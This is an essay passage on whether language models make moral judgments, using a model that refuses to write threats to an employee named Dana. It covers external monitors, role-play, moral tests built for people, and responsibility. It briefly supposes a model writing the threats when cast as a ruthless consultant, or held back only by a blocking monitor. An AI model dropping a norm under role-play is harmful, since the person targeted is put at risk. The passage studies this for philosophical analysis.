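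Whether a disposition is the model's own depends more on how it works now than on how it arose. Suppose the model is ready to write the threats, but a separate program scans its replies and blocks them. The model has not accepted a norm, just as a drunk man has not decided against driving if a friend takes his keys. This is a problem for Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, who list a monitor that intercepts bad proposals among the mechanisms that could play the role of human motives. They could reply that the person is the whole system, including the monitor. But the monitor would still have to respond to what makes threats wrong, and not just to threatening words. There is more reason to call the norm the model's own if the refusal comes from the processing that represents what would happen to Dana, and if the refusal changes when the relevant facts change.

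The more serious doubt is whether a language model has a stable point of view from which to accept a norm as its own. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) mentions the idea that a language model is a superposition of perspectives. It can produce answers from many contradictory moral standpoints and may not have one of its own. The model that refused the manager might draft the messages without objection if asked to play a ruthless consultant. An actor can also play such a role, but he still has his own views when the play is over.

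Researchers could look for such views in a model by giving its actions effects outside the story. An actor who plays a thief does not steal from the audience. If the model will write a threat in a script but declines, in every role, to send one from a real email account, that would be some evidence of a norm that belongs to the model and not to a character. If its conduct still changes with the role, a norm may belong only to the character it is playing.

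### Tests made for people

Even if a language model passed every test of moral judgment that psychologists have given to people, its success might show little about whether it makes moral judgments. According to UAB Reporter, May notes that psychologists designed these tests to reveal human biases and errors. Models have other weaknesses, which the tests were not built to find. In one case that he and his co-authors describe, models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

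Hubbard and colleagues' study shows how a test can lose its meaning when the participants change. They adapted a test in which people make three kinds of choice. A "taboo" choice sets a moral value against an ordinary one, such as workers' safety against profit. A "routine" choice is between ordinary values, such as higher pay and a shorter commute. In a "tragic" choice, two moral values conflict, as when a chief executive can afford to improve only one of a factory's safety and its treatment of the environment. People find tragic choices the hardest, apparently because giving up either value distresses them.

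In April 2025 the researchers gave the test to four models, 15 times each. All the models chose the moral value in every taboo choice. But on average they rated the tragic choices as no harder than the routine ones. GPT-4o showed the human pattern of difficulty in 13 of its 15 trials, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed it in only one.

If we read these ratings as we would read a person's, GPT-4o was distressed and Claude was not. Hubbard and her co-authors would reject this reading, since they think no model feels distress. But then it is unclear what the ratings measure. GPT-4o may have learned how people describe tragic choices. Claude's lower ratings do not show that it overlooked the moral values, because it chose those values whenever they conflicted with ordinary ones.

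The tests that researchers have written for models also have problems. Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, surveyed 45 sets of moral test cases. Nine named a moral theory without explaining it, and eight more gave no theoretical basis for what they meant by morality. Most derived at least partly from three earlier sets, which relied mainly on Reddit and paid online workers. A model that agrees with the answers in these sets may have learned the opinions of a fairly narrow group of people.

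Clausen and her colleagues define moral judgment broadly, as evaluating behaviour or situations by norms or principles. They add that this is an inherently human capability, which language models mimic. Their definition does not support that claim, since a model that evaluated the manager's plan by a norm would meet the definition. Models and people do process information differently, as they stress, but a calculator also adds differently from a child, and both are still adding.

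The objection to human tests applies to a model's failures as well as its successes, so critics who distrust its good results should not rely on its bad results from the same tests. The objection also applies more to some tests than to others. A rating of difficulty is useful only if we know what normally produces it, but a test that varies only Dana's consent can show whether the model's answers depend on that consent, whatever produces the answers.

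### One standard, a scale or several standards?

People who disagree about the refusing model could agree on one conception and apply it everywhere, so that they would at least know what they were disagreeing about. But any single dividing line will seem arbitrary in some cases, such as when a model applies a norm in conversation but ignores it when operating a web browser.

A scale would avoid this. Kumar's proto moral judgments would fit on it, and the philosopher James Moor proposed four levels of ethical agent, which Véliz summarises. An agent at the lowest level only has effects that matter morally. One at the second has safety or honesty built into its design, as a cash machine does. One at the third can identify ethical problems and work out solutions, and one at the highest also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Véliz thinks that nothing can reach the third level without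 the fourth, because only a sentient being could identify moral problems and respond adequately to them. Fu's examples are some evidence against this, at least if recognising plagiarism and advising the user to retract the paper is an adequate response.

A single scale works poorly because the abilities do not develop in a fixed order. A language model may be better than a child at explaining when a promise binds, but worse than a rat at feeling anything for a companion. A combined score would hide what people disagree about. Grading each ability separately makes more sense. For example, researchers could grade how firmly a model accepts a norm by how many kinds of pressure it withstands and how often irrelevant details mislead it.

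Perhaps the standard should depend on why someone is asking. Dana's employer may only want to predict whether the model will write threats next month, which requires knowing how the model behaves but not why it behaves that way. Even then, knowing why may be useful. May and his co-authors argue that moral competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will keep behaving well when many people use it, since a system that responds to the right considerations is less likely to fail in an unfamiliar case.

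A hospital that asks a model for advice on allocating organs for transplant needs it to identify the considerations that matter, weigh them sensibly and explain its answer. The hospital need not care whether the model feels sorry for the patients who will have to wait. But a widow who asks whether she was wrong to turn off her husband's ventilator may care very much whether her adviser understands grief, and good reasoning might not be enough for her.

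Responsibility requires even more. To blame the model for helping to frighten Dana, we would want there to be something that could answer for what it did and act differently afterwards. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that Rawls's powers belong to someone who exercises them over a whole life, and they doubt that a copy of a model that runs for a few minutes could be a person, even if it could be sentient. Some people would also say that blame is pointless if its target cannot feel guilty. Freire and colleagues separate moral competence from moral agency, which includes responsibility, and both from moral status, which concerns whether others can wrong the system.

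The objection to varying the standard is that it lets people choose the answer that suits them. A developer could advertise its model's moral judgment to hospitals, then argue that the model is only a tool and makes no judgments when a victim of its threats sues. Word choice can have effects even without bad faith. Freire and colleagues cite a study in which describing AI systems as agents or as instruments changed how people divided responsibility for harm between the systems and their creators.

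People could reduce this danger by stating the purpose and the standard before they see the results. It also helps to remember that choosing a standard does not change what the model can do. A girl may be tall enough for a fairground ride and too short for the basketball team, but her height is the same in both cases. The standard is easier to overlook with "makes moral judgments" than with "tall enough", because "makes moral judgments" sounds like a complete description.

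It therefore seems better to keep one meaning for "moral judgment" and to ask separately, with evidence for each question, whether the model behaves reliably, gives good advice or deserves blame. Acceptance of norms is the best candidate for that meaning, because unless the model accepts a norm, it and the manager do not disagree about whether he may frighten Dana. The model must take the norm to bind both him and itself, whatever anyone wants or permits. It need not have examined the norm, so a four-year-old can also count as making moral judgments.

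This conception need not decide the matter against sentimentalists. Nichols's theory already needs some form of acceptance, and Prinz could say that people accept norms by being disposed to feel anger and guilt. The conception does exclude a mere reaction to harm. It leaves open whether something without feelings can accept a norm. Perhaps such a thing cannot, if Gibbard is right that acceptance includes a tendency to feel guilt or resentment. But the developer would have to take a position on this and keep to it. If it told the hospital that its model judges intimidation to be wrong, it could not withdraw the claim in court, though it could still argue that the model is not the one to blame.
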